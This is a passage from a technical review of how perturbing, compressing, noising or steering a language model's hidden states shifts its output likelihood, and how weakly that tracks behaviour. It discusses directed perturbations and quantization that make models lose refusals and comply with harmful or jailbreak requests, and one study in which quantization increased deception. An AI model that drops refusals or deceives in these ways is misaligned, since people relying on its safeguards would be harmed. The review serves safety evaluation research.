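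The human labels also seem to cover only unperturbed responses, and a judge may do worse on the output of a disturbed model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this problem for attacks that work through the prompt. Human raters labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 22% of them harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The judges would do better on a normal mix of responses, because the test mostly lacked easy cases, such as plain refusals, which the first judge had not flagged. False alarms particularly benefited attacks that generate many responses and keep the most harmful-looking one. They may inflate the any-layer rate in a similar way, since it counts a request if even one of many responses looks unsafe.

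The results also depend on what counts as unsafe. Gu and colleagues illustrate a successful perturbation with a response that announces a guide to a dangerous activity in one sentence but contains no instructions. The model failed to refuse, but it gave no harmful information. In the benchmark they built from successful cases, the researchers cut responses off at 50 tokens, which is often too short to show whether the model would have gone on to give usable details or refused after all.

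### Missing controls

Gu and colleagues already had most of the data for the most direct test. They could compare the rise in NLL for each request and layer with the judge's verdict on the new response, and report how well the rise predicts the verdict. An AUROC near 1 would support using NLL as a probe for safety, while one near 0.5 would show that both measurements respond to perturbation but are otherwise unrelated. The study reports only that both tend to rise.

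Even a good AUROC would not show whether the NLL reflects safety in particular or general damage to the model. Testing this would require perturbing the model while it answers harmless prompts, such as recipe requests. If the NLL of a recipe rises as much per token as that of a refusal, the perturbation has disrupted the model's output in general. Gu and colleagues tested maths and common-sense questions only to check a protective training method, not to measure what the perturbations do. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this control by reporting perplexity, general ability and unsafe rates together for each perturbation.

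*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) uses random perturbations as a control for directed ones, under the same size limit. If directed perturbations do more damage, the difference can't be due to general sensitivity to any change of that size. The study also scores the responses with two models, but bases its claims about this difference on only one of them, a classifier trained to detect harmful responses. Gu and colleagues also compare random and directed perturbations, but with a single judge and, for most models, a single random seed.

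Scoring reworded refusals would show whether the lost probability went to them. Scoring a harmful answer would also help, because a fall in its NLL is more worrying than a rise in the NLL of one refusal. Averaging the likelihood shift over several responses per request, sampled from the original model, would give an estimate of the KL divergence, which at least limits how much the risk can have grown.

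Comparisons of total NLL need to control for response length, because the total tends to grow with every token. The paper's formula sums NLL over the whole response, but the values in its main plot, mostly between 1 and 5, look more like per-token averages. The paper reports a perplexity of about 4 for Qwen2.5 7B's original responses, or 1.4 nats per token, which would total roughly 70 nats for a 50-token response. If the plots show totals, a model that refuses at length could look more fragile than one that refuses in a few words.

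### What the protective training adds

Gu and colleagues present NLL as a diagnostic for finding sensitive directions in a model's hidden states, and they could reply that they never offered it as a substitute for judging responses. In three of four models, the perturbations that raised NLL most also produced many more unsafe responses. Their strongest evidence is a training method that also uses NLL. They perturbed vulnerable layers during training and adjusted the weights to keep the original safe response likely under the perturbation. They then blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's general abilities.

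After this training, the worst-layer rate on requests kept out of training fell in all six models, which suggests that the likelihood of the safe response has something to do with safety. The largest drop was from 0.60 to 0.28, in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, and the smallest was from 0.35 to 0.30, in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

The training results are good evidence that making safe responses more likely under perturbation can protect a model. They fit the bound in the previous section, under which a model that keeps its original probabilities can't become much more harmful. They don't test the converse, which the use of NLL as a probe depends on, that a model is less safe when the original response becomes less likely.

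The results also don't show that the perturbations were necessary. The method is ordinary safety training on safe responses to harmful requests, with perturbations added, and the same training without them might have had much of the same effect. Some of the results suggest this. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the unsafe rate of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B fell from 63% to 16%, apparently with no perturbation during the test. Comparing these models with ones trained on the same responses without perturbations would show how much of the improvement is specific to robustness. Measuring the NLL of the safe responses before and after training would show whether the models whose NLL improved most also had the largest gains in safety.

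## Likelihood and behaviour under compression, noise and steering

Gu and colleagues perturbed hidden states to test a model's safety. Developers and researchers also compress models to run them on cheaper hardware, add noise to study them, and add vectors to their hidden states to change their behaviour. Several studies of these changes report both likelihood and behaviour, and the two often don't change together.

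### Quantization, pruning and the perplexity check

*Quantization* stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Weights usually take 16 bits each. With 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 values, so the software splits the weights into small groups, often of 64, and gives each group its own scale. It then rounds every weight to the nearest available value. If the values in a group are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15, a rounding error of 0.013. A model with 7 billion weights shrinks from 14 GB to about 4 GB.

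*Pruning* removes weights by setting them to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest ones, while a method called Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs tend to be. Some researchers remove whole layers.

A compressed model should behave like the original, and the usual check is perplexity on standard text, such as Wikipedia articles. This check needs no questions, answer key or judge. It uses the quantity that pretraining minimised, and averaging over many thousands of tokens can detect slight damage.

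Perplexity detects severe failures. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes a faulty 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B whose NLL rose by 9.3 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 11,000. But according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), perplexity is poorly suited to detecting the loss of a narrow ability, such as defining rare words, because common tokens dominate the average.

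Developers also use perplexity to tune quantization methods, but *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that errors of the same size can produce the same perplexity and still reduce accuracy by different amounts. On Llama 3.2 3B, rounding activations to 4 bits and adding Gaussian noise as large as the rounding error gave the same perplexity, but the noise reduced TriviaQA accuracy 3.1 times as much.

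### Changed answers behind a stable average

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with copies compressed by six quantization schemes. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or wrong to right, changes the paper calls *flips*. Only one scheme, which stored weights in 8 bits, caused almost no flips. When the researchers pruned a model with Wanda or dropped its last layers, flips also rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

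Gains and losses balance even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the model's best and second-best options. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so compression changes a larger share of them. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, one 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Wrong answers that change also become right more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

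Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If compression changes 5% of the right answers, the model loses 30. If compression also changes 15% of the 400 wrong answers and half of those become right, the model gains 30. Accuracy stays at 60%, although 6% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

Flips often came with worse writing in the larger models. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 graded out of ten, Llama 2 70B scored 7.43, while its 4-bit copies scored between 6.80 and 7.02. Some compressed copies of smaller models scored higher than the originals, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading.

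Perplexity, like accuracy, can stay the same when individual changes cancel out. If a model gives two tokens in a text a probability of 0.4 each and its compressed copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.16 in both cases, so the perplexity over those tokens stays at 2.5. Dutta and colleagues compared log-probabilities token by token on Wikipedia text and found that the quantized models' values looked like the original's with symmetric noise added.

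On text sampled from the original model, increases and decreases in NLL can't fully cancel on average, because the average rise is the KL divergence, which is positive whenever the two models' distributions differ. On human-written text, they can cancel, and a damaged model may even score better than the original. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) found that rounding Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits improved its perplexity but degraded 18.7% of its active features. These features are patterns in the hidden states that a separate network has learned to pick out. Damage to them need not affect what a user sees, but it could mislead a researcher who uses them to interpret the compressed model.

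### How many tokens change

Counting flips requires questions with known answers. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, instead measured how often a compressed model's most likely next token differs from the original's when both read the same text. Across 802 compressed or noisy copies of 19 models, this rate was close to the *total variation* between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over all positions:

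TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, over all tokens v

If two tokens' probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.45 and 0.55, the total variation is 0.15 and the most likely token changes. The fraction of positions where the most likely token changed was a median of 1.05 times the average total variation, so when the average total variation is 0.04, the most likely token changes at about 4% of positions.

KL divergence is harder to convert into changed tokens. For small perturbations, the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's size, while the number of changed tokens grows in proportion to the size. The number of changed tokens therefore depends more on the square root of the divergence at each position than on the average divergence. For example, suppose the divergence averages 0.01 nats over 100 positions. If it is 0.01 nats at every position, the average square root is 0.1. If it is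 1 nat at one position and zero at the others, the average square root is 0.01, and at most one token can change.

For one model on one kind of text, KL divergence ranked compressed copies almost perfectly by how many tokens had changed. But when Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, KL divergence was lower for the copy with more changed tokens in 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for total variation.

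KL divergence and the rate of changed tokens don't show whether the changed tokens matter. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had the same KL divergence on maths problems, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8.

### Refusals in compressed models

Refusals are rare in Wikipedia articles, so there is little reason to expect perplexity on such text to track how often a model refuses. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured both in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They quantized the *KV cache*, the vectors that a transformer computes for earlier tokens and reuses when it generates later ones. This perturbs the activations but leaves the weights unchanged. They then counted how many of each model's refusals on AdvBench turned into compliance.

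Changes in perplexity did not reliably show how many refusals a model lost when its cache was compressed. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity rose only from 5.22 to 5.37. With a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.7%, although its perplexity rose from 6.43 to 30.96, which is a good reason to reject a model anyway. Perplexity was a useful warning sign for Qwen2.5 7B. It rose about 1,800-fold with a 6-bit cache, and the model lost 90% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache.

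This count excludes compliant responses that turn into refusals, so ordinary instability could inflate it. But Llama lost only 0.8% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, which suggests that instability accounts for little of Mistral's 15.2% loss.

Xu and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a few directions in the hidden states, while perplexity reflects every direction. They estimate that the refusal directions are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding, but this estimate assumes the signal along them is very weak.

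Other measures of text quality can also stay steady or improve while a model becomes less likely to refuse requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and storage format. In ten of them, text quality improved or fell by at most about two points, while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. In the most extreme case, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, similarity to reference texts rose by 8.5 points and the refusal rate fell by 68. The study did not use perplexity, so it is only indirect evidence about likelihood.

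Kaya's measurements come closest to the likelihood shift, with the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts as the reference responses. To measure behaviour, Kaya gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts and had another model judge whether they complied. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of them. The table shows how its copies differed:

| Copy of Llama 3.2 3B | Change in NLL per token (nats) | Change in compliance (points) |
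|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.000 | −1.3 |
| Half the default 4-bit rounding error | +0.005 | −5.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +0.032 | +1.0 |
| Default 4-bit | +0.038 | −10.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | +0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, 4-bit | +0.069 | −16.0 |

AWQ and GPTQ use sample data to choose the rounded values, and MXFP4 is a different 4-bit number format. The copy with the largest rise in NLL also had the largest drop in compliance, so the two are somewhat related. But AWQ and the default method raised NLL by almost the same amount, and only the default method clearly changed compliance. Half the default method's rounding error would raise perplexity by 0.5%, which a routine check would probably miss.

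Kaya also made copies by shuffling the default method's rounding errors or replacing them with Gaussian noise, which changed the pattern of the errors but not their size. These copies lost as much likelihood as the default method's, or somewhat more. Their compliance changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with an average of −1.1. Whether compliance rises or falls therefore depends on the particular errors, not just their size.

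The default 4-bit copy complied less often, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was no better at recognising harm. The NLL figures are also limited because they come from replies to harmless prompts. Scoring the original model's refusals of the jailbreak prompts might have predicted the change in compliance better.

In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), by contrast, 4-bit quantization increased both deception and compliance with harmful requests. Instruction following, refusal and deception worsened independently, so a good measure of one would not have been enough to predict the others.

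### Noise that a model can locate

Compression errors often behave like noise, and one might expect noise in a model's activations to make the affected text less likely. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell where such noise occurs. They gave the model two copies of a sentence and, while it processed one copy, perturbed the outputs of the attention step and the small network in every layer. They either added Gaussian noise or applied *dropout*, which sets random entries to zero and scales up the rest. They then asked the model which copy they had perturbed.

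All eight open-weight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached at least about 80% accuracy once the perturbation was strong enough, and most reached 100%. Guessing would give 50%. At moderate strengths, the models still correctly answered at least 95% of simple comprehension questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals, so the perturbation did not simply make them choose the affected sentence whatever the question.

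One possible explanation was that the perturbed sentence had a lower likelihood and the models chose the less likely sentence. Fornasiere and colleagues first compared a perturbed second copy with the unperturbed first copy. The second copy was more likely, but this comparison is a weak test because models easily predict a sentence they have just read. They then scored the second copy with and without the perturbation. For most models, the perturbation made the sentence more likely, which contradicts the explanation.

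They suggest, but did not confirm, that the models expected a perturbed copy to follow a normal one because the prompt announced a perturbation. The results rule out the simplest likelihood-based strategy for most of the models, but a model could still use a more complicated pattern in the probabilities.

The finding also matters for robustness tests because the sentence's NLL fell under perturbations that the models could detect very well. A researcher who looked only at the NLL might have concluded that the perturbation did no harm. Random perturbations consistently raised the NLL in the tests by Gu and colleagues, and the use of repeated sentences may explain the difference.

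### Steering and how researchers score it

*Steering* adds a chosen vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is a hidden state, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength and direction of the change. In *contrastive activation addition*, researchers run the model on pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. They take the difference between the two hidden states in each pair and average it over all the pairs to get v.

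A simple test gives the model two answers and compares their logits with and without steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applies the softmax to these two logits alone and uses the resulting probability of the answer that shows the behaviour as its score. Some researchers prefer scores based on likelihood because they take little compute, can be compared across models using the same answers, and are continuous, so they can register changes too small to alter the greedy response.

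Steering can change a model's token probabilities without changing the text it generates, as an example in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) shows. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-term thinking, then had it choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. Steering raised "immediate" from outside the ten most likely tokens to a probability of 0.39, equal to that of "latter". The model wrote that it preferred the latter option, so the steering seemed to have failed, but a sampled response could easily have gone the other way.

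They also show why multiple-choice scores can mislead. They steered the same model towards corrigibility, a willingness to let people change it, and asked it to authorise a more formal tone. When the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options, the model agreed. When the prompt omitted them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

Pres and colleagues therefore score complete answers in an ordinary chat format. Each prompt has one fixed answer that shows the behaviour and one that shows the opposite. Successful steering should make the first more likely and the second less likely. Steering towards short-term thinking made both less likely. On the hardest quarter of the examples, the rescaled log-likelihood fell by 0.02 for short-sighted answers and 0.05 for far-sighted ones, so scoring only the far-sighted answers would have made the steering look successful.

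This method still does not test what the model itself writes. GPT-4 wrote the fixed answers, and Llama might almost never produce anything like them. If steering raises an answer's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁸, its log-likelihood rises by 4.6 nats, but no user is likely to see that answer.

Later work found a similar gap between fixed answers and free text. Raj steered four instruction-tuned models towards or away from seven behaviours, choosing the layer and strength on one set of questions and testing them on another. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945, and the learned vectors worked much better than random vectors of the same length. The likelihood scores were therefore consistent and responded to the direction of steering, but the effects carried over unevenly when the models wrote freely.

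A score restricted to two answers also doesn't show how much probability goes to other answers, the problem Guo and colleagues found in their forecasting test. Steering can damage other abilities too. When choosing the steering strength, Raj limited the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings both stayed within a limit of one percentage point and kept their effect on new questions, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points.

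### When the prompt changes instead

Output likelihood can also fall with little change in accuracy when researchers alter the prompt rather than the model's internals. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested LLM-jp-3, a model trained on Japanese and English, on 2,000 fill-in-the-blank questions about geography and culture. The researchers added long passages about a region's culture and history, followed by an instruction to act as if in that place. With the longest passages, the model's output probabilities shifted downwards, but accuracy fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

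The difference in accuracy amounts to about 20 questions. The paper describes the result as a loss of both confidence and robustness, but the evidence for lower confidence is much stronger. Accuracy on the Japanese questions was 0.24 with Japanese passages, but only 0.04 with English passages of the same relative length. The study also does not report how many individual answers changed, so many may have changed even where accuracy fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

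## Measuring the stability of a prediction directly

The experiments in the last two sections changed a model and then measured the effect on its output. Researchers can also calculate how large a change to a hidden state must be before the model picks a different token. The size of this change can differ greatly between two predictions with the same probability.

### One probability, two distances

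The logit of a token is the dot product of the final hidden state with the token's *output vector*, which is its row in the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their logits z₁ and z₂ differ by ln 9 = 2.20. To reverse the choice, a perturbation has to close this gap, and it does so fastest if it points from the first token's output vector w₁ towards the second's, w₂. The smallest perturbation that produces a tie has the length

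(z₁ − z₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

If the two output vectors are 1 unit apart, this length is 2.20. If they are 4 units apart, it is 0.55, because the same movement changes the gap four times as much. The first token's NLL is 0.105 nats in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

With more than two tokens, stability depends on the shortest distance to any competitor, and the closest competitor may not be the second most likely token. Suppose the top token leads the second by 2 logits and the third by 5, and its output vector is 1 unit from the second's and 4 units from the third's. Dividing each lead by the separation between vectors gives distances of 2.0 and 1.25, so a smaller change can switch the prediction to the third token than to the second, although the third token's probability is only 0.6%.

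Temperature has no effect on these distances. Halving it raises the 0.9 in the two-token example to 0.99, but the two tokens still tie at the same point.

The formula describes a perturbation in the worst direction, and perturbations of the same length in most other directions have far less effect. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so a random perturbation typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. If the output vectors are 1 unit apart, a random perturbation would have to be about 141 units long to have even a 16% chance of reversing the choice.

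Compression behaves more like the random case. Felicio found that most compression methods shift the gap between the top two tokens about as much as random noise with the same KL divergence, and narrow it as often as they widen it. For small perturbations, this gives a simple estimate:

share of tokens that change ≈ ½ × density of near-ties × average shift in the gap

The density is the share of positions per nat of gap, measured where the gap is close to zero. If the density is 0.05 per nat and the average shift is 0.2 nats, about 0.5% of tokens change. At some positions, even a negligible perturbation can change the token. In 16-bit arithmetic, the top two tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.2% of greedy steps.

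### The Token Constraint Bound

*Beyond Confidence* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that uses the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. It starts from the *Jacobian* of the softmax output, a table of how fast each token's probability changes as each entry of the hidden state changes.

Raising the logit of token i by a small amount raises its probability pᵢ by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times that amount and lowers every other probability pⱼ by pᵢpⱼ times it. A small change Δh to the hidden state moves all the logits at once, and adding up the effects gives

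Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ (wᵢ − μ) · Δh, where μ = Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ

The vector μ is the average output vector, weighted by probability. Each row of the Jacobian is therefore pᵢ(wᵢ − μ). The square root of the sum of its squared entries limits how far the list of probabilities can move per unit of Δh, to a first approximation. If the list may move by at most ε, the largest permitted perturbation is the *Token Constraint Bound*:

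bound = ε / √( Σᵢ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖² )

For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p and output vectors a distance D apart, the bound is ε / (√2 × p(1 − p) × D). With ε = 1, the opening example has a bound of 7.9 when the vectors are 1 unit apart and 2.0 when they are 4 units apart, although the NLL is the same in both cases.

Liu and colleagues tested this dependence by moving the output vectors of the ten strongest competitors halfway towards the top token's vector, or the same distance away from it, while holding the probabilities fixed. For 90% of prompts, the bound rose when the vectors moved closer and fell when they moved away. The test mainly checks the algebra, since the distances are part of the bound's formula.

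### When an undecided model looks stable

A perturbation smaller than the bound can still change the model's choice. In the example, the bound is 7.9, but a perturbation of 2.20 reverses the choice. Part of the discrepancy comes from the tolerance, ε, which Liu and colleagues set to 1 in every experiment because they only compare values with each other. That tolerance is large, since two lists of probabilities can never be more than 1.41 apart, and a change of 1 would take the example from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.19 and 0.81.

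A stricter tolerance does not fully solve the problem. With ε = 0.57, the smallest change that produces a tie, the bound is still 4.4, twice the true distance. The bound is too large because the first-order estimate assumes that the probabilities keep changing at their initial rate, whereas p(1 − p) rises from 0.09 to 0.25 as the prediction approaches a tie.

The next table compares the two measures when all output vectors are 1 unit apart and ε is 1:

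| Probabilities | Smallest change that reverses the choice | Token Constraint Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.60 | 71 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.20 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 for each of 100 tokens | 0 | 14 |

A model that gives 100 tokens equal probability gets a higher score than one that gives a single token 90%, because each of the 100 probabilities is small and can't change much in absolute terms. Yet a tiny perturbation is enough to change the first model's top token.

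This is defensible if the target is the whole list of probabilities. But Liu and colleagues also present the bound as the largest perturbation a model can take before its leading prediction changes significantly, and the ranking is wrong for that purpose.

They measured how flat the probabilities were using the *effective vocabulary size*, 1 / Σ pᵢ², which is 1.2 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and 100 for an even split over 100 tokens. On 309 varied prompts, the bound's correlation was 0.95 with this measure and −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits. So on ordinary prompts, a high bound mostly means that the probability is spread over many tokens, and the top token's lead tends to be smaller.

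On 360 prompts chosen to make the model confident, the correlation with flatness fell to 0.08 and the correlation with the gap rose to 0.62. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing confident predictions with each other, but this requires first checking that they are confident.

Another experiment fits the same account. Liu and colleagues expected good context to make predictions more stable. They put 16 different openings before the same continuation and measured how much each differed in meaning from a target opening. The bound rose almost linearly with this difference, which explained 91% of its variation. Predictions after less relevant openings therefore scored as more stable, probably because those openings left the model less sure what to write.

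### The instabilities that perplexity missed

Liu and colleagues, who ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, argue that the bound reveals problems that perplexity does not. In one test, they told the model to repeat "banana" five times and then say it had finished. The bound dropped sharply at several points, often just as the second most likely token gained probability. Later, the bound stayed high while the model was stuck in a loop.

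The perplexity of the whole sequence averages over such moments. But the probability of the second token at each step showed many of the same dips, so perplexity misses them largely because it averages. A token-by-token plot of the NLL might have worked nearly as well.

A second case was a maths problem about Felix, who earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and has made $60 from 12 trees. The model correctly calculated that he trimmed 20 branches per tree. When the researchers added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% and the bound rose from 8 to 47. When the prompt had no worked examples and included an instruction to solve the problem algebraically, the answer was still wrong and the bound was about 49,000.

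A stable prediction can be wrong. In these two cases, the effective vocabulary size was 1.04 and 1.00, so the model also gave its wrong token nearly all the probability. Neither likelihood nor the bound detects confident errors like these. In the maths tests, the researchers measured the bound just before the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. As with likelihood, a high value at that point may only mean that the model is about to repeat its own conclusion.

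Liu and colleagues' most practical claim is that the bound helps people write better prompts. They revised prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound, and compared them with prompts chosen because they gave the right answer a low NLL. Average accuracy was similar, at 0.72 and 0.70, but when they varied the wording or the examples slightly, worst-case accuracy was 0.65 for the prompts revised with the bound and 0.40 for the others.

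This is a large gain, but it is hard to attribute to the bound. The researchers also reworked examples and instructions by hand, which could have helped by itself. The figures in a related table, which the paper calls illustrative, are inconsistent. For the harder MMLU questions, the table lists an average gap of 1.5 between the top two logits and an average effective vocabulary of 1.01, but an average gap of 1.5 requires an average effective vocabulary of at least 1.4.

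The same table is evidence against using the bound to compare questions. With the original prompts, the bound averaged 1,983 on the harder MMLU questions and 772 on those the model usually got right. Yet worst-case accuracy was 0.15 on the harder questions and 0.80 on the others.

### Beyond the last layer

Both the bound and the distance to a tie describe changes to the final hidden state only. In that space, each token wins within a single region with flat sides. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) mapped which token won at each point on a grid of perturbations around a near-tie. The winning regions were broken into many separate patches. A linear last layer in exact arithmetic cannot produce such a pattern, so it must come from earlier layers or from rounding.

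The last layer is also a special case because no other position uses its output, so perturbing it can affect the rest of a response only through the token the model picks. A perturbation in a middle layer, such as those Gu and colleagues used, also changes the information that later positions receive from the perturbed position. A large distance to a tie at the last layer is therefore no evidence that the model would withstand a perturbation in an earlier layer.

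### Using stability to predict correctness

Stability might still help predict whether an answer is right, whatever its limits as a measure of robustness. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCPS, a confidence score based on this idea. CCPS uses likelihood to choose the perturbation, whereas Gu and colleagues used it to measure the perturbation's effect. CCPS then estimates confidence from how the model responds to the perturbation.

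For each token of an answer, the method calculates the gradient of the token's NLL with respect to the final hidden state, which equals μ − w, where w is the token's output vector. The token loses probability fastest in this direction. With two tokens, the gradient points straight at the competitor and is the shortest route to a tie. With more tokens, it points towards a mixture of competitors. In the earlier example with three tokens, it would point mainly towards the second token, although the third is closer.

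CCPS then moves the hidden state along this direction in five steps of 4 units, up to a distance of 20, and calculates the logits after each step. From these it derives 75 features per token:

- 12 describe the unperturbed prediction, including the token's probability, the entropy and the gap between the top two logits.
- 3 describe the perturbation as a whole: the length of the gradient, the total loss of log-probability over the steps, and the size of the perturbation needed to change the top token.
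- 32 summarise the predictions after the steps, for example by the lowest and the average gap between the top two logits.
- 28 summarise the differences from the original, such as the KL divergence.

The perturbation size needed to change the token corresponds to the distance in the opening example, measured along the gradient. If the method determines this size only from the five steps, the measure is coarse, since true distances of 2.20 and 0.55 would both count as 4.

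A small neural network turns the features into a probability that the answer is correct. It has 9,542 trainable weights for multiple-choice answers, where the answer is a single token, and about 22,000 for open-ended ones, where the network has to combine information from several tokens. Khanmohammadi and colleagues first trained part of the network to separate the features of right and wrong answers, then trained all of it to predict correctness, leaving the language model unchanged.

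### Results and missing comparisons

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, and Mistral Small 24B. They trained a separate network for each model and answer format on about 18,600 answers from common question sets. They tested the networks on MMLU, in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and on the harder MMLU-Pro.

Compared with the strongest earlier method, they report that CCPS lowered the ECE by about 55% and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points on average. The averages hide a difference between formats. The table gives the mean over the four models, with the best competing method chosen separately for each model and measure:

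| Test | ECE, best competitor | ECE, CCPS | AUROC, best competitor | AUROC, CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MMLU, open-ended | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Nearly all the gain in AUROC came from multiple-choice questions. On open-ended answers, a method that fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers had a higher AUROC for two of the four models.

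The most impressive result is the low ECE of 0.04 on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5 14B got 81% of the training questions right but only 51% of those in MMLU-Pro, so a network that had learned only its success rate on the training questions would have given scores that were far too high. The low ECE shows that the network had learned something that carried over to harder questions.

It is less clear whether the perturbations are responsible for the result. The final hidden state, the output matrix and the chosen token together determine all 75 features, so the perturbations add no information beyond what the last layer already contains. They may put that information in a form that a small network can use. Training the same network on only the 12 unperturbed features could test this, but the study reports no such test. It also does not include the plain likelihood of the answer as a baseline.

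The nearest substitute is LitCab, which learns a correction to the logits and then scores an answer by its adjusted likelihood. For Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice MMLU, LitCab and CCPS both had an AUROC of 0.77, although LitCab needed 525 million trainable weights. CCPS did much better on the two Qwen models. An analysis of the trained networks showed that the entropy of the unperturbed prediction and several features from the perturbed states were both consistently important. The network was also more confident when a larger perturbation was needed to change the token.

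The method also requires access to the model's internals, a gradient for each token and labels for thousands of answers. For multiple choice, the labels came from matching letters. For open-ended answers of up to 30 tokens, GPT-4o-mini judged which were correct, so the network may have learned some of its grading mistakes.

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) left CCPS out of their comparison, calling it infeasible to perturb every token in reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. They trained more than ten other confidence estimators on 10,000 questions and tested them on six unseen datasets, using answers from six reasoning models.

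The highest average AUROC was 0.67, for a text classifier that used only the text of the reasoning. The best estimator based on hidden states reached 0.66, and one based on token probabilities reached 0.64. These results suggest that trained scores lose much of their value when reasoning is long and the questions are new, though they don't show how CCPS would have performed.

### From correct answers to safe ones

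Neither Liu and colleagues nor Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested refusals. As a measure of safety, the distance to a tie would have the same weakness as the likelihood of one refusal, because it does not depend on what the competing token means. Suppose a refusal starts with "I", whose logit is 0.5 higher than that of "Sorry" and 6 higher than that of "Sure". If the output vector for "I" is 1 unit from the vector for "Sorry" and 2 units from the vector for "Sure", the distances to a tie are 0.5 and 3.0. The refusal looks fragile because "Sorry" is close, even though "Sorry" would probably start another refusal.

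A researcher could measure only the distance to openings that usually lead to compliance, which is 3.0 in this example. This would address the question more directly and take a single pass through the model. But someone would have to list those openings, and a response that starts with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal. A harmful response can also be very stable, like the wrong answer about Felix.

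CCPS could in principle learn to predict harm if its labels marked responses as safe or harmful. For it to measure robustness, the labels would have to record whether each response stayed safe after a perturbation in an earlier layer. Either version would need enough failures to learn from, but harmful responses can be too rare to appear even once among 18,600 training responses.

Researchers could collect more failures with jailbreak prompts or stronger perturbations, but the network would then learn to recognize those failures, and its scores might be inaccurate for rarer failures with other causes. A safety score trained on hidden states would also have to stay accurate when those states are perturbed. The toxicity classifier that Sahoo and colleagues tested did not stay accurate under such perturbations.
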